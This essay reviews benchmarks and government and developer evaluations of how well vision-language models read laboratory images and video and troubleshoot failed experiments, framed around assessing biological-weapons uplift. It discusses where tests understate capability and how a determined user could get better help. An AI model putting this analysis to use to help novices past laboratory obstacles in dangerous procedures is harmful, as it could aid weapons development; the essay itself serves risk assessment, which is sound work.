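Claude Opus 5's score rises from 24.4% to 65.8% when it can use tools to crop and measure the image. These tools add no scientific knowledge, so the model must already have had the knowledge for most of the extra answers but been unable to apply it to what its encoder extracted from the picture. Lau and colleagues call this a perception gap. They attribute the remaining errors, on about a third of the questions, mainly to an interpretation gap, in which the model misreads scientific conventions or misapplies what it knows.

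The gain may not have come from the tools alone, because the tool-assisted models also had far more tokens to reason with and could work from the original file. Cropping that file can restore detail that resizing would have blurred, as with the balance display described earlier. Running the models without tools but with the same number of tokens would separate these effects, though a user can benefit from the gain without knowing its cause.

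A test without tools can therefore badly understate what a model can do. An evaluator who gave Claude Opus 5 only the image would report that it fails three times out of four, but with tools it gets two out of three right for less than a dollar. The surrounding software also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 9 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode. This is a problem of elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test.

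Lau and colleagues nevertheless treat the image-only score as the main result, because they want models that can interpret images quickly and cheaply. That suits a drug company screening hundreds of thousands of images, but it is less suited to estimating misuse, because someone with one failed experiment and a week of work at stake would pay a dollar and wait for an answer.

Models can sometimes measure a figure more accurately by reading it directly than by using code. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro for solving physics olympiad problems, some of which require measurements from a figure. Without code, the model measured accurately only some of the time. It usually did better with code, but when a data point lay exactly on a grid line, the model could read the value perfectly from the image, while code might introduce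 an error of about 1%. The system therefore lets the model choose whether to use code.

### Recognising an object and measuring it

Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models of the time on MaCBench, a test they introduced in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*. On average, the models identified laboratory equipment correctly 77% of the time, but got only 46% right when they had to reason about a laboratory scene, for example by comparing the hazards of two similar set-ups.

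The models had more striking difficulties with spatial relations. They matched hand-drawn molecules to the correct written formula 80% of the time, but scored only 24% when asked how two molecules with the same atoms differed in arrangement, about 10 points better than guessing. On graphs from X-ray diffraction, a method for studying crystals, they found the highest peak 74% of the time but ranked the peaks correctly only 28% of the time. They did considerably better when Alampara and colleagues supplied the peak positions as text, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in reading the values from the image.

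Alampara and colleagues found that models named equipment better than they judged hazards, and inferred that models could not bridge the gaps in tacit knowledge that come up in discussions of biosafety. This inference goes further than their evidence, because comparing the hazards of two set-ups is only a small part of practical know-how, and the models they tested are now two years old.

Instruments are a simpler test of measurement, because a thermometer has a correct reading that a person can find with little training. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,272 real photographs of 26 types of instrument and added 1,170 computer-generated images. They counted any reading within a reasonable interval as correct. The best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 30.2% of the real photographs.

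The model nearly always identified the type of quantity being measured, giving the right unit 96% of the time. It read 80% of digital displays correctly, since these mostly require reading printed numbers. It correctly read 32% of dials, 22% of straight scales such as rulers and measuring cylinders, and only 4% of instruments that combine several kinds of scale, such as some water meters.

Most of the errors were small in the image but still made the answer wrong. For example, a model would use the right method to read an ammeter and find the needle, but place it one mark too far to the left. Detailed instructions for reading each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points, and extra reasoning helped other models little or not at all. This again suggests that the errors come from perception, because instructions should have helped a model that lacked the method.

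Bias toward common readings also caused errors. One Qwen model answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs, probably because clocks in advertisements often show that time. Correct answers could also hide errors. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the spacing of the marks on a measuring cylinder, then made a second mistake that happened to cancel the first. A test that scored only the final number would mark this correct, but the same method would probably fail on another cylinder.

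These figures are already out of date. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announced a Google model for controlling robots that inspect factories. On Google's own test of reading pressure gauges, level indicators and digital readouts, the previous version scored 23%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 67% and the new model 86%, or 93% when it zoomed in and ran code. Three months later, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) extended the work to rulers and liquid thermometers.

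A developer's test of its own product, on instruments it trained the model to read, is likely to overstate the model's ability, and the 93% there isn't comparable with the 30.2% on Lin and colleagues' harder mixture. But the rise from 23% to 86% was on one test, so these models can clearly learn to read instruments. Independent results remain less favourable, at least when the needle moves. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on video clips of circular, straight and Vernier scales, and found that they had only a limited ability to follow the needle and interpret the scale.

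Progress on reading gauges has limited relevance to misuse, because most people can read a gauge themselves. Judging whether a result looks right depends more on comparing bands, counting colonies and noticing what is missing. VIALS comes closer to testing these skills, and even the best tool-assisted models still get about a third of its questions wrong. VIALS covers interpretation but not advice on what to do next, which the UK AI Security Institute has tested with photographs.

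### How errors add up over a procedure

Reading errors compound, as the beginner's mistakes did in the ten-step procedure. If a procedure needs ten readings and the errors are independent, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time gets all ten right 60% of the time. At 65% accuracy, roughly the best tool-assisted score on VIALS, the chance of getting all ten right falls to about 1%.

A person relying on such a model may succeed more often than once in a hundred attempts, because many readings are easier than a VIALS question and procedures often tolerate a small error. In chemistry problems, at least, mistakes also lower accuracy less than the multiplication suggests. Guo and colleagues compared models that had to build on their own earlier answers with models that received the correct result of the previous step. On problems with images, carrying their own mistakes forward lowered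 the models' scores by 0.4 to 5.5 points. However, Guo and colleagues gave partial credit, which does not apply to an experiment that fails.

Users can also ask the model again or check its answer another way. The next table gives the chance that all ten readings end up correct under several strategies, still assuming that errors are independent and that no check rejects a correct reading.

| How the user treats each reading | 95% accurate | 65% accurate |
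|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first answer | 60% | 1% |
| Asks three times and takes the majority answer | 93% | 4% |
| Has a check that catches half of all errors, and repeats once | 77% | 7% |
| Has a check that catches every error, and repeats once | 98% | 27% |
| Has a check that catches every error, and repeats up to twice | over 99% | 65% |

Repeating a reading and taking the majority answer makes a good model excellent but helps a mediocre one little. With a model that is 65% accurate, a user would have to ask nearly thirty times per reading to have a 60% chance of getting all ten readings right. If the user could check each answer perfectly, at most three attempts per reading would give a slightly better chance.

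Even this overstates the value of asking again, because models tend to get the same questions right each time and the same ones wrong. If a model had a 26.5% chance of answering every VIALS question correctly and its runs were independent, it would get about 2% of the questions right in all three runs and 60% right at least once. The best actual figures are just under 17% and about 40%. For most questions, none of the three attempts was correct, so a vote could not have selected a correct answer.

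Checking one model's answer against another's helps only if the models make different mistakes. In one VIALS question, models had to identify which panels in a set of tissue slides clearly showed blood vessels. Two panels did, but five of the nine models named the same single panel. A user who consulted several of those five would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

Users also cannot rely on a model's confidence ratings to decide which readings to repeat. Lau and colleagues had the models, working without tools, rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For the seven models that gave enough low ratings to compare, answers rated 4 or 5 were 6 to 20 points more accurate than the rest. But no model got more than 30% of these high-confidence answers right. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave high ratings to more than 96% of its answers, so its ratings were almost useless for spotting errors.

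Checks that don't depend on the model's vision work better. Suppose a student photographs a measuring cylinder of water and a model gives the volume as 25 millilitres. That much water weighs about 25 grams, so the student can check the reading by weighing the water on a balance. The balance has a digital display, which models and people both read best. The model could also suggest this check.

Such checks are easier to find for measurements than for explanations of why an experiment failed. If a model attributes a brown smear on filter paper to the wrong choice of paper, the pupil has no second instrument that gives the true cause. The pupil can only repeat the experiment with different paper and see whether the colours separate. This takes a few minutes with felt-tip pens, but repeating a procedure with living cells may take weeks.

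## Advice on failed experiments from a photograph

The third premise is that vision-language models can use a photograph of a failed experiment to explain what went wrong and what to do differently next time. A pupil with a brown smear on her filter paper, for example, needs that advice more than an exact description of the smear. This requires a model to connect what the photograph shows with common mistakes at that step, and then recommend a change that works.

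The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published the most direct evidence in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

### Questions a beginner would ask

AISI based its questions on problems a novice would run into while following a written laboratory procedure. Its examples are identifying colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination and interpreting test equipment readings. Each question combines images with text worded the way a novice would ask for help.

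In a harmless question of this type, a user might send a photograph of a plate of baker's yeast with a fuzzy green patch near the edge and ask whether the plate is still usable. A good answer would identify the patch as mould, advise starting a fresh plate and suggest how the mould got in.

Two of the three tasks are about bacteria and one is about viruses. AISI does not name the procedures. Experts scored 42% and 64% on the bacterial tasks and 48% on the viral one. AISI ran each task 20 times with every model and averaged the results. Until shortly before the report, the models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could. According to the note on AISI's chart, a model first beat the experts in the second quarter of 2025, on two of the three tasks.

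A model could beat these experts without a very high score. AISI plots each model's result as a multiple of the experts' result, so a model at 1.2 on the first bacterial task would have scored about 50%, which is far from a complete answer.

AISI also tested troubleshooting with written questions. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did. The best biology scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or about 83%. Advice based on images therefore reached expert level roughly a year after advice based on text. This delay is a rough measure because the two sets contain different questions, but it fits the finding that models often misread images.

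### How to grade advice

Good advice can take many forms, so an evaluator can't compare it with one correct answer. AISI's image tasks build on an earlier set of tests in which models write long laboratory instructions. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) explains the grading method. Experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and another model grades each answer against it.

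The grader gives each answer two scores. The first, from 0 to 10, estimates how likely the instructions are to work. For this score, the grader goes up the levels of the rubric and stops at the first one whose requirements the answer does not fully meet. A score below 5 means that something essential is missing. The second score gives partial credit for useful items anywhere in the answer, even if an early omission would ruin the experiment. The grader scores each answer ten times, and AISI takes the median.

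One of these tests asks for instructions to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. The grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, feasible. AISI then had human experts check a small sample of passing answers from several models, and the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the grader had accepted a generic DNA carrier when the rubric required the answer to name a specific one.

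The experts' stricter scores may not have been the better guide. The experts were following the rubric closely instead of using their own judgement, and Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether naming the carrier makes much difference to success. They also report that the grader scores an answer too low when it uses a valid approach that the rubric's writers did not think of, and that it occasionally gives credit for information the answer does not contain.

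If AISI graded the image tasks in a similar way, a lenient grader might have favoured the models even if it was equally lenient with people. A model readily writes a page mentioning every common cause of a problem, while a busy expert may write two sentences about the most likely one. The expert's answer would earn fewer marks on a rubric but might be just as useful to the person asking.

The image tasks nevertheless fill a gap that Pencharz and colleagues had identified. Their original tests involved no trial and error, though they thought troubleshooting a failed experiment was likely to be a major bottleneck in practice. They proposed adding follow-up questions, such as one where the user sends a picture of a petri dish and asks whether it seems right.

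### What outsiders cannot check

AISI withholds information about its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it does not name the models or companies in its results. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had previously shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies. Keeping the questions themselves secret is reasonable, since publishing a realistic question about a dangerous procedure with a model answer could help someone carry it out.

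But outsiders can check little of this, because AISI does not report how many image questions there were, how many experts answered them, or whether those experts had time to look things up. It also reports no text-only control, so outsiders can't tell how often a model would have given the same advice without the picture. Publishing these details would probably reveal little sensitive information.

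Repeating each question 20 times doesn't make up for having few questions. Suppose a task has ten questions, and a model's success rate varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of its average is then 30/√10, or about 9.5 points, and running each question another hundred times would hardly reduce it. A model could score 10 points above the experts just because of which questions were chosen. With a hundred questions, the standard error would be 3 points.

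Other limitations suggest that the results understate what today's models can do. AISI says it may underestimate the best possible performance because it does not always build custom software around a model or let it use as much computing power as it could. On VIALS, tools more than doubled the scores of several models. AISI's results also cover only models released by October 2025, so they include none from the past year.

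### The Virology Capabilities Test

More is publicly known about the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed and several AI companies use. Ho and Berg (2025) describe it in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. The test's questions cover troubleshooting complex laboratory work with viruses, often include images, and often depend explicitly on tacit knowledge. The test's writers aimed for practical questions whose answers are not on the internet.

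Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, even with internet access. The figure is low partly because of the format SecureBio recommends, in which an answer counts as right only if the person or model selects all the correct statements in a list and none of the incorrect ones.

Suppose that each list has five statements and that judgements about them are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time then gets all five right on 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions. Raising the accuracy per statement to 85% doubles the score to about 44%. When Ho and Berg wrote, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%. It clearly did better than the experts, but a score twice as high as theirs does not necessarily reflect twice as much knowledge of virology.

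TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on the test, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, so models still have room to improve. A model can outscore the experts and still get difficult questions wrong. Ho and Berg think Anthropic overlooked this in 2025 when it called the test saturated because its model had passed the expert baseline.

They also point out that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Some of the experts' and models' "errors" may therefore be disagreements with the answer key. This makes it harder to know what beating the experts would mean in a laboratory, where the experiment either works or fails.

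The overall score is an even weaker measure of vision because it includes text-only questions, and a model could in principle reach 48% mainly by answering those. Even a question with an image may include enough text for a model to work out the answer using what it learned in training.

### What developers have reported

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. In the card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI says that most of its tests for severe risks focused on the model's text and vision capabilities. But including images in tests does not by itself show how much the images helped.

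Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports results from a "multimodal virology" test. This was very probably the Virology Capabilities Test, since Ho and Berg found that test in the same card. Anthropic also used FigQA, a set of questions about scientific figures. Figures are usually tidier than a photograph of a failed experiment, and they come from work that succeeded well enough to publish.

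Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. Anthropic based that decision on many tests, including written trials and expert attempts to get dangerous help, so the decision cannot be attributed to the model's ability to interpret images.

Developers reported their test results unevenly. Google DeepMind sometimes reported results on the Virology Capabilities Test under its earlier name, VMQA. When Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025, they found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested for biological risks.

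The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures safety rather than ability. OpenAI sent the model forbidden requests that combined text and images and checked whether its replies were safe. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can pass this test by refusing, whether or not it understands the picture, so a good result doesn't show how well it could troubleshoot an experiment.

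Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes four tests of practical laboratory ability, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which it considers one of the main bottlenecks for novices. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of them. OpenAI treats the model as capable of giving novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, but says this is a precaution and that further laboratory studies could overturn it.

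These scores need careful interpretation because OpenAI counts refusals as successes. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 72% if refusals count as successes, 42% if they count as failures, and 60% if they are left out. Counting them as successes makes sense for estimating an upper limit on danger, since someone who got past the refusals might receive correct answers. But it also gives a higher score to a model that refuses more, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of GPT-6 Astra's scores to its safety training rather than greater ability.

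VIALS uses the opposite rule. Lau and colleagues retried each refused question up to three times and counted it as wrong if the model still refused. They excluded Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked most of the questions. Under this rule, it would have looked almost unable to read scientific images.

### Why models can beat experts here and fail on VIALS

In mid-2025, AISI found that a model beat experts, but more than a year later the best models answered only about a quarter of VIALS questions correctly from the image alone. Models are unlikely to have become worse at reading images, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

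| Test | What the model must produce | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, images | Advice for a novice | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts on two of three tasks |
| AISI, written biology questions | Troubleshooting advice | 44% | About 83% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Every correct statement in a list | 22.1% | 48% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| VIALS | A short, exact answer | Not reported | 26.5%, or 65.8% with tools |

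This is partly because advice can often be right even when the reading is inaccurate. If mould has spread across the plate of yeast, the student should start again whether the model counts 40 colonies or 43. On VIALS, that miscount would usually earn no credit. Some advice depends on an exact reading, such as how much more water to add to a solution, and a model that misreads the scale will give the wrong answer in either kind of test.

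How good a model's score looks also depends heavily on how well experts do on the same test. Because of how Lau and colleagues chose the VIALS questions, a specialist in the right field should get nearly all of them right. The experts in AISI's comparison scored between less than half and two-thirds of the marks, depending on the task. A model that scored 45% on both tests would beat AISI's experts on one of the three tasks but fall far short of the score expected of a specialist on VIALS.

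The experts may have done so badly on questions a beginner would ask because they specialised in different procedures, like the biologists who took MicroVQA. Or the photographs may have fit several possible causes of the failure, or the experts may have stopped writing before covering everything in the rubric. Only the first explanation would mean that the models had useful knowledge the experts lacked.

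A model may also be able to guess the cause of the failure from the text that comes with the photograph. Suppose the pupil writes that she stood her filter paper in water and got a brown smear. Suppose also that in 60% of such cases the ink line was below the surface. A model that ignored the photograph and always blamed the ink line would be right 60% of the time. If the photograph raised accuracy to 75%, only 15 percentage points would be due to vision. Under a lenient rubric, the model could get full marks without looking at the photograph by listing the three most common causes.

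The same habit lowers models' scores on VIALS. One question asked which features on a map of a DNA loop were at least a certain length. GLM-4.6V relied on the typical length of such features instead of measuring them on the map, and answered incorrectly. In troubleshooting, however, relying on what is typical is often the right strategy, because common mistakes are by definition the most likely explanation. A model with mediocre vision can therefore give good advice about ordinary failures.

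A list of typical mistakes helps much less with unusual failures, which are the ones for which a novice most needs an expert. If the pupil drew her ink line in the right place and her pen contained only one brown dye, the list will lead her to repeat a chromatography experiment that had worked.

The two sets of results are compatible. The models have a lot of knowledge about what goes wrong in laboratories, and they can interpret images well enough to apply some of it to photographs. A would-be weapon maker could benefit from that knowledge whether the model drew it from the picture or the text.

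### Whether such tests measure real danger

Ho and Berg's main criticism is that good scores on biological tests are weak evidence that AI lets amateurs build weapons, because the tests leave out much of the real work. They argue that bad scores are more informative, since a model that does badly probably adds little risk.

A low test score can be stronger evidence than a high one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would give an amateur dangerous help, and that 95% of dangerous models score highly on a test, but so do 50% of harmless ones. A low score reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%, while a high score raises it only to about 17%.

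Even a low score on an image test should reassure people less than Ho and Berg suggest, because they assume that a dangerous model would do well. A capable model may do badly when tested without tools, as Claude Opus 5 did on VIALS. If poor elicitation meant that only 60% of dangerous models scored highly, a low score in the same example would leave an 8% chance that the model is dangerous, hardly less than before the test.

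Ho and Berg also object to how tests simplify laboratory work. ProtocolQA, another set of questions that developers use, takes published procedures, inserts errors and asks models to find them, but someone following the procedure in real life could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to look up, though they still doubt that one can infer real uplift from it.

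A photograph makes a question more realistic, but an image question still doesn't test some difficult steps. A novice has to carry out the procedure, notice that something might be wrong, take a clear enough picture of the right part and then act on the model's advice. Somebody has already done the first three by the time the model receives the question, and the test ends before the last.

In Ho and Berg's account, the sceptics' strongest objection is that existing tests mostly miss physical (somatic) skill and access to equipped laboratories. Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists do not seem to consider somatic knowledge much more important than other obstacles. They add that much tacit knowledge is not somatic, so tests can still capture part of it, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

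They also complain about secrecy. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that score. That would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic did not state the range. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard that lists what outside readers need to know about chemical and biological tests. A shared standard could fix such omissions without revealing dangerous questions.

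Ho and Berg would give more weight to tests by third parties such as AISI, because developers have an incentive to test too little or to report less risk than they find. AISI does not have that incentive, but outsiders cannot check its image results either.

One way to answer the criticism is to include people in the tests. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, reports that in one study, non-experts with language models outperformed a group with only the internet on nearly all tasks, and beat experts on several tests. This suggests that non-experts can draw on at least some of a model's knowledge. But the study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't answer the objection about laboratory work.

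Pencharz and colleagues defend automated tests on practical grounds. They accept that studies with human participants are the gold standard, but these can take weeks, and companies release new models faster than anyone can run such studies. An automated test can at least show which models deserve a longer study. That is a good reason to keep using image questions, but a high score still isn't evidence that a novice would succeed.

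Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections for Claude Opus 4, because a company can reasonably take precautions against a danger it has not demonstrated but cannot rule out, especially when the possible harm is very large. They expect laboratory studies to provide stronger evidence, but warn that these can also mislead. A study may overestimate uplift if its harmless task is too easy or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to find. It may underestimate uplift if participants have less time and motivation than someone determined to make a weapon.

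## Following laboratory work on video

A photograph of a failed experiment shows the outcome, but the mistake may have happened an hour earlier. A model then has to infer the cause from whatever traces remain, often by assuming the most common one. If someone filmed the work, the model can look for the mistake directly, but only if it can follow what the person is doing, which is harder than reading a still image.

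### What video adds

Suppose a student makes a row of salt solutions, each weaker than the last. She should put a new tip on her pipette before each tube, but she forgets once and carries some of a stronger solution into a weaker one. All the liquids are clear, so a photograph of the finished row doesn't show the mistake. But a recording shows her hand moving from one tube to the next without going to the box of tips.

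Several other common mistakes leave little or no trace. The table lists examples and what a model would need from a recording to notice each one.

| Mistake | Trace in a final photograph | What the recording must show |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two liquids in the wrong order | Often none | A clear view of each addition |
| Waiting two minutes instead of ten | Perhaps a weak result | The start and end of the wait, with times |
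| Reusing a pipette tip | None if the liquids are clear | The hand between the two tubes |
| Releasing the plunger too fast | Perhaps bubbles | Several frames within half a second |
| Leaving out a step | Often none | The whole procedure, without gaps |

Durations should be the easiest of these, because some systems give the model the time of every frame. Hand movements are the hardest, since most of a brief movement can fall between two sampled frames.

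Omissions are also difficult because proving that a step didn't happen requires an unbroken view, while a single frame can prove that one did. If the student's shoulder blocks the camera for ten seconds, the model may report that she skipped a step she carried out during that time.

Filming also takes foresight. Anyone can photograph a failure after noticing it, but a recording helps only if the camera was already running.

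### How general models did on LabSuperVision

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, the chip maker Nvidia and elsewhere, reports the most detailed test of this ability. The system it describes monitors laboratory work through smart glasses. The glasses send clips of 5 to 10 seconds to a server, where a vision-language model processes them at four frames per second and compares them with the written procedure. The wearer then gets the next instruction or a warning. At four frames per second, the half-second stroke of a pipette plunger gets two frames.

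Cong and colleagues built a benchmark called LabSuperVision to test whether existing models could follow laboratory work on video. Seven researchers wore cameras or smart glasses while they worked and recorded more than 200 sessions (or more than 240; both figures appear in the paper). Most sessions lasted 2 to 10 minutes, and the longest lasted 45. They took place at ordinary benches, in rooms for growing cells and around large instruments.

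Each session has a reference procedure written by an expert. A team of five experts marked when each step began and ended, and labelled errors such as a breach of sterile technique, a step that didn't match the procedure or a wrong waiting time. Many of the errors are deliberate, so the correct answer is certain. But a scientist who skips a step on purpose probably makes a cleaner mistake than a beginner who hesitates, goes back and loses track.

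The benchmark has two tasks. In one, the model must write out the procedure step by step from a recording, including details such as amounts. In the other, it must identify handling errors and departures from the reference procedure. Five human experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant a perfect match, and GPT-5 scored them separately with the same rubric.

Cong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason-1 and a small Qwen model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at writing the procedure, with 2.86 out of 5, and Cosmos-Reason-1 scored 2.24. Leading models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2 at finding errors. Similar tests in materials science laboratories led to the same conclusion.

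The models probably did better at writing procedures because a model that recognises a common experiment can fill in much of the procedure from its training, even where the recording is unclear. Giving a model only the name of the experiment would show how much of the procedure it can write without the recording. The same knowledge is much less useful for finding errors, and may even hinder it. If nearly everyone who does the experiment shakes the tube, the model may write that a student shook it when they did not.

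To tell a student which step she left out, the model has to notice what she did in the video. With photographs, by contrast, it can often give good advice by guessing the typical cause of a problem.

The scores do not measure how useful the help would be. Cong and colleagues give no expert baseline, so it is unclear how many errors a qualified person would catch from the same recordings. A model could also score 2 by finding the most serious error and missing several trivial ones, or the reverse.

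### The specially trained model

Cong and colleagues then trained their own models, starting from Alibaba's Qwen, on LabSuperVision, films from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, and FineBio, a collection of laboratory videos that experts had annotated. The models first learned from videos paired with text. In a second phase, they produced several answers to each prompt and received rewards for accurate procedures, attention to safety and sufficient detail.

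The largest model detected errors with more than 90% accuracy and beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on every measure that Cong and colleagues used.

The 90% can't be compared directly with the 2 out of 5 because the two figures use different scales. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often errors occur. Suppose a recording has 100 steps, 10 of which contain an error. A model that never reports an error has 90% accuracy but catches no mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad steps catches 9 of the 10 errors but also raises 9 false alarms. Half its warnings are then wrong, and a beginner who trusts them will repeat 9 steps that were done correctly.

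Cong and colleagues also drew their training and test data from the same collections, using 80% for training, 10% for checking progress and 10% for the final test. Only seven people recorded LabSuperVision, so a test video could easily show a person, a room and a procedure that also appeared in the training data. Cong and colleagues do not mention keeping all the recordings of one person or procedure in the same subset. The model may therefore have learned partly how errors look in these particular laboratories, and may do worse in others.

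The test may also have been small. If Cong and colleagues divided LabSuperVision by session, the final tenth contained about 20 recordings. A score of 18 out of 20 would be consistent with a true accuracy from 68% to 99%. Scoring several clips from each recording would give more answers, but clips of the same person doing the same experiment are not independent tests.

Finally, Cong and colleagues built the benchmark, trained the model and ran the test themselves. This is normal for a first paper, but it means nobody else had checked the result.

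According to cong-lab's *LabOS-VLM-7B*, the developers trained a smaller version of the model on the films and FineBio and validated it on LabSuperVision. Keeping LabSuperVision out of training would make it a fairer test, but the 90% result comes from a model more than thirty times larger, trained on a different mixture of data. The description of another release of the small model, labos1's *LabOS-VLM-7B*, advises users to expect less reliable results from prompts unlike those in its training data.

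Despite these doubts, the result suggests that training can correct much of general models' weakness on laboratory video, as it did for reading gauges. Training such a model for a particular weapons-relevant procedure would require recordings of that procedure and experts to label the errors, which a group without expertise lacks. But a model that learns to notice a general bench error, such as a reused pipette tip, in a harmless experiment can probably notice it in any other.

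### Results from newer tests

The LabSuperVision scores for general models are old, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published LabSuperVision scores. Other tests give some idea of where newer models might still struggle, though none measures quite the same thing.

*ExpVid* (2025) tested 19 leading models of the time on videos of real experiments from peer-reviewed video publications. Its easiest questions cover tools, materials and actions. The next level, as Shanghai AI Laboratory describes it, requires a model to put the steps in a clip in order, pick out the missing step from a list or predict what comes next. The hardest questions require it to draw scientific conclusions from the experiment. The models were good at coarse recognition but did much worse on more demanding tasks.

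A model can often predict the next step of a standard experiment without using the clip, but it has to check the clip to find a missing step. Finding the missing step is still easier than the error task in LabSuperVision, because the model chooses from a list of candidates.

*SciVideoBench* (2025) also reports consistently low accuracy for both commercial and open models. Its questions cover concepts, quantities and what would have happened under different conditions. They require scientific knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model misread the video.

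*EgoErrorVQA* (August 2026) tests whether models can detect and classify mistakes in first-person videos of people following procedures in various settings, including laboratories. Models still did worse than people, but separating the analysis into stages improved their results substantially, so a model's score depends partly on how the tester uses it.

Tools could help with video as they did with the still images in VIALS. A model that can step through a recording, enlarge the hands and return to an unclear moment should catch more than one that receives a fixed set of frames. But in the test on momentary events, models often failed even when the frames contained the evidence. An evaluator would have to test 2026 models with such tools on laboratory recordings to know whether the tools make up for that weakness.

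### Telling identical tubes apart

Some information is missing from a recording, however good the model is. Many laboratory tubes look identical and contain clear liquids, so a video can show that a student picked up a tube but not whether it was the right one.

In *BioVL-QR*, Nishimoto, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by sticking small QR codes on tubes, bottles and equipment. A biochemistry student wearing a head-mounted camera made 23 recordings of four routine experiments, totalling about two hours. The student worked normally, without holding the labels up to the camera.

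In a sample of frames where the student was touching a labelled object, the software read only 61% of the codes. It read 68% of the codes three centimetres wide and 45% of those one centimetre wide. Hands covered the codes, and fast movement blurred them even though the camera recorded in high resolution at 30 frames per second.

Nishimoto and colleagues therefore added software that finds whatever object a hand is touching. When a code is readable, the system stores the object's appearance with its name. When the code is hidden, it chooses the stored object that looks most similar. This helps with equipment, but identical tubes look nearly the same, so the system still can't reliably tell them apart when their codes are hidden.

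They then used the labels to help a small specialised model find when each step of a written procedure took place. On average, the share of frames the model assigned to the correct step rose from about 38% to 43%. The next table compares its timings with those of two people who marked the same steps independently. An overlap of 100% would mean that both gave the same start and end times.

| Experiment | Average number of steps | Overlap between two people | Overlap between model and people |
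|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting DNA | 5 | 74% | 51% |
| Separating DNA on a gel | 7 | 84% | 38% |
| Making a gel | 6 | 82% | 21% |
| Purifying DNA | 19 | 71% | 19% |

People agreed fairly well even on the purification, which has many short steps, but the model mostly failed there. The model also had an advantage, because Nishimoto and colleagues trained and tested it on the same videos. They argue that this did not leak the answers, since the training did not use the marked times. But the results don't show how well the model would handle a new recording.

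This was not a modern general-purpose model, and current ones may do much better at finding steps. They would still need a way to identify the liquids. That need makes automatic monitoring harder but does little to stop someone who wants help, because a cooperative user can write large labels on the tubes or say aloud what each contains.

### Turning an expert's work into instructions

A recording can also preserve what a skilled person does, including details they would never think to write down. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* describes a system for this purpose in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Researchers film their work, and the system writes a procedure from the video, their speech and existing written instructions. It also looks for errors, and it judges whether an instrument is ready by comparing the instrument's current performance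 with past decisions about when to go ahead.

The developers tested the system on work with mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by measuring their mass. They report that it captured practical expertise that the usual documentation leaves out and identified common mistakes. They also acknowledge that it needs to get better at recognising specialised objects and judging where things are. Those weaknesses matter when the user must choose the right part and connect it in the right place.

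Speech may be as important as vision in such a system. If an expert says while filming that she always waits for the bubbles to rise, the model can write this down without understanding the picture. A text-only model can then use the written record to advise a beginner, so video may spread practical knowledge even to people who have no access to a vision-language model.

Someone with the skill has to make the recording first, so the method is of limited help to a group that cannot find an expert. It also works better for relational knowledge than for somatic skill, which still takes practice.

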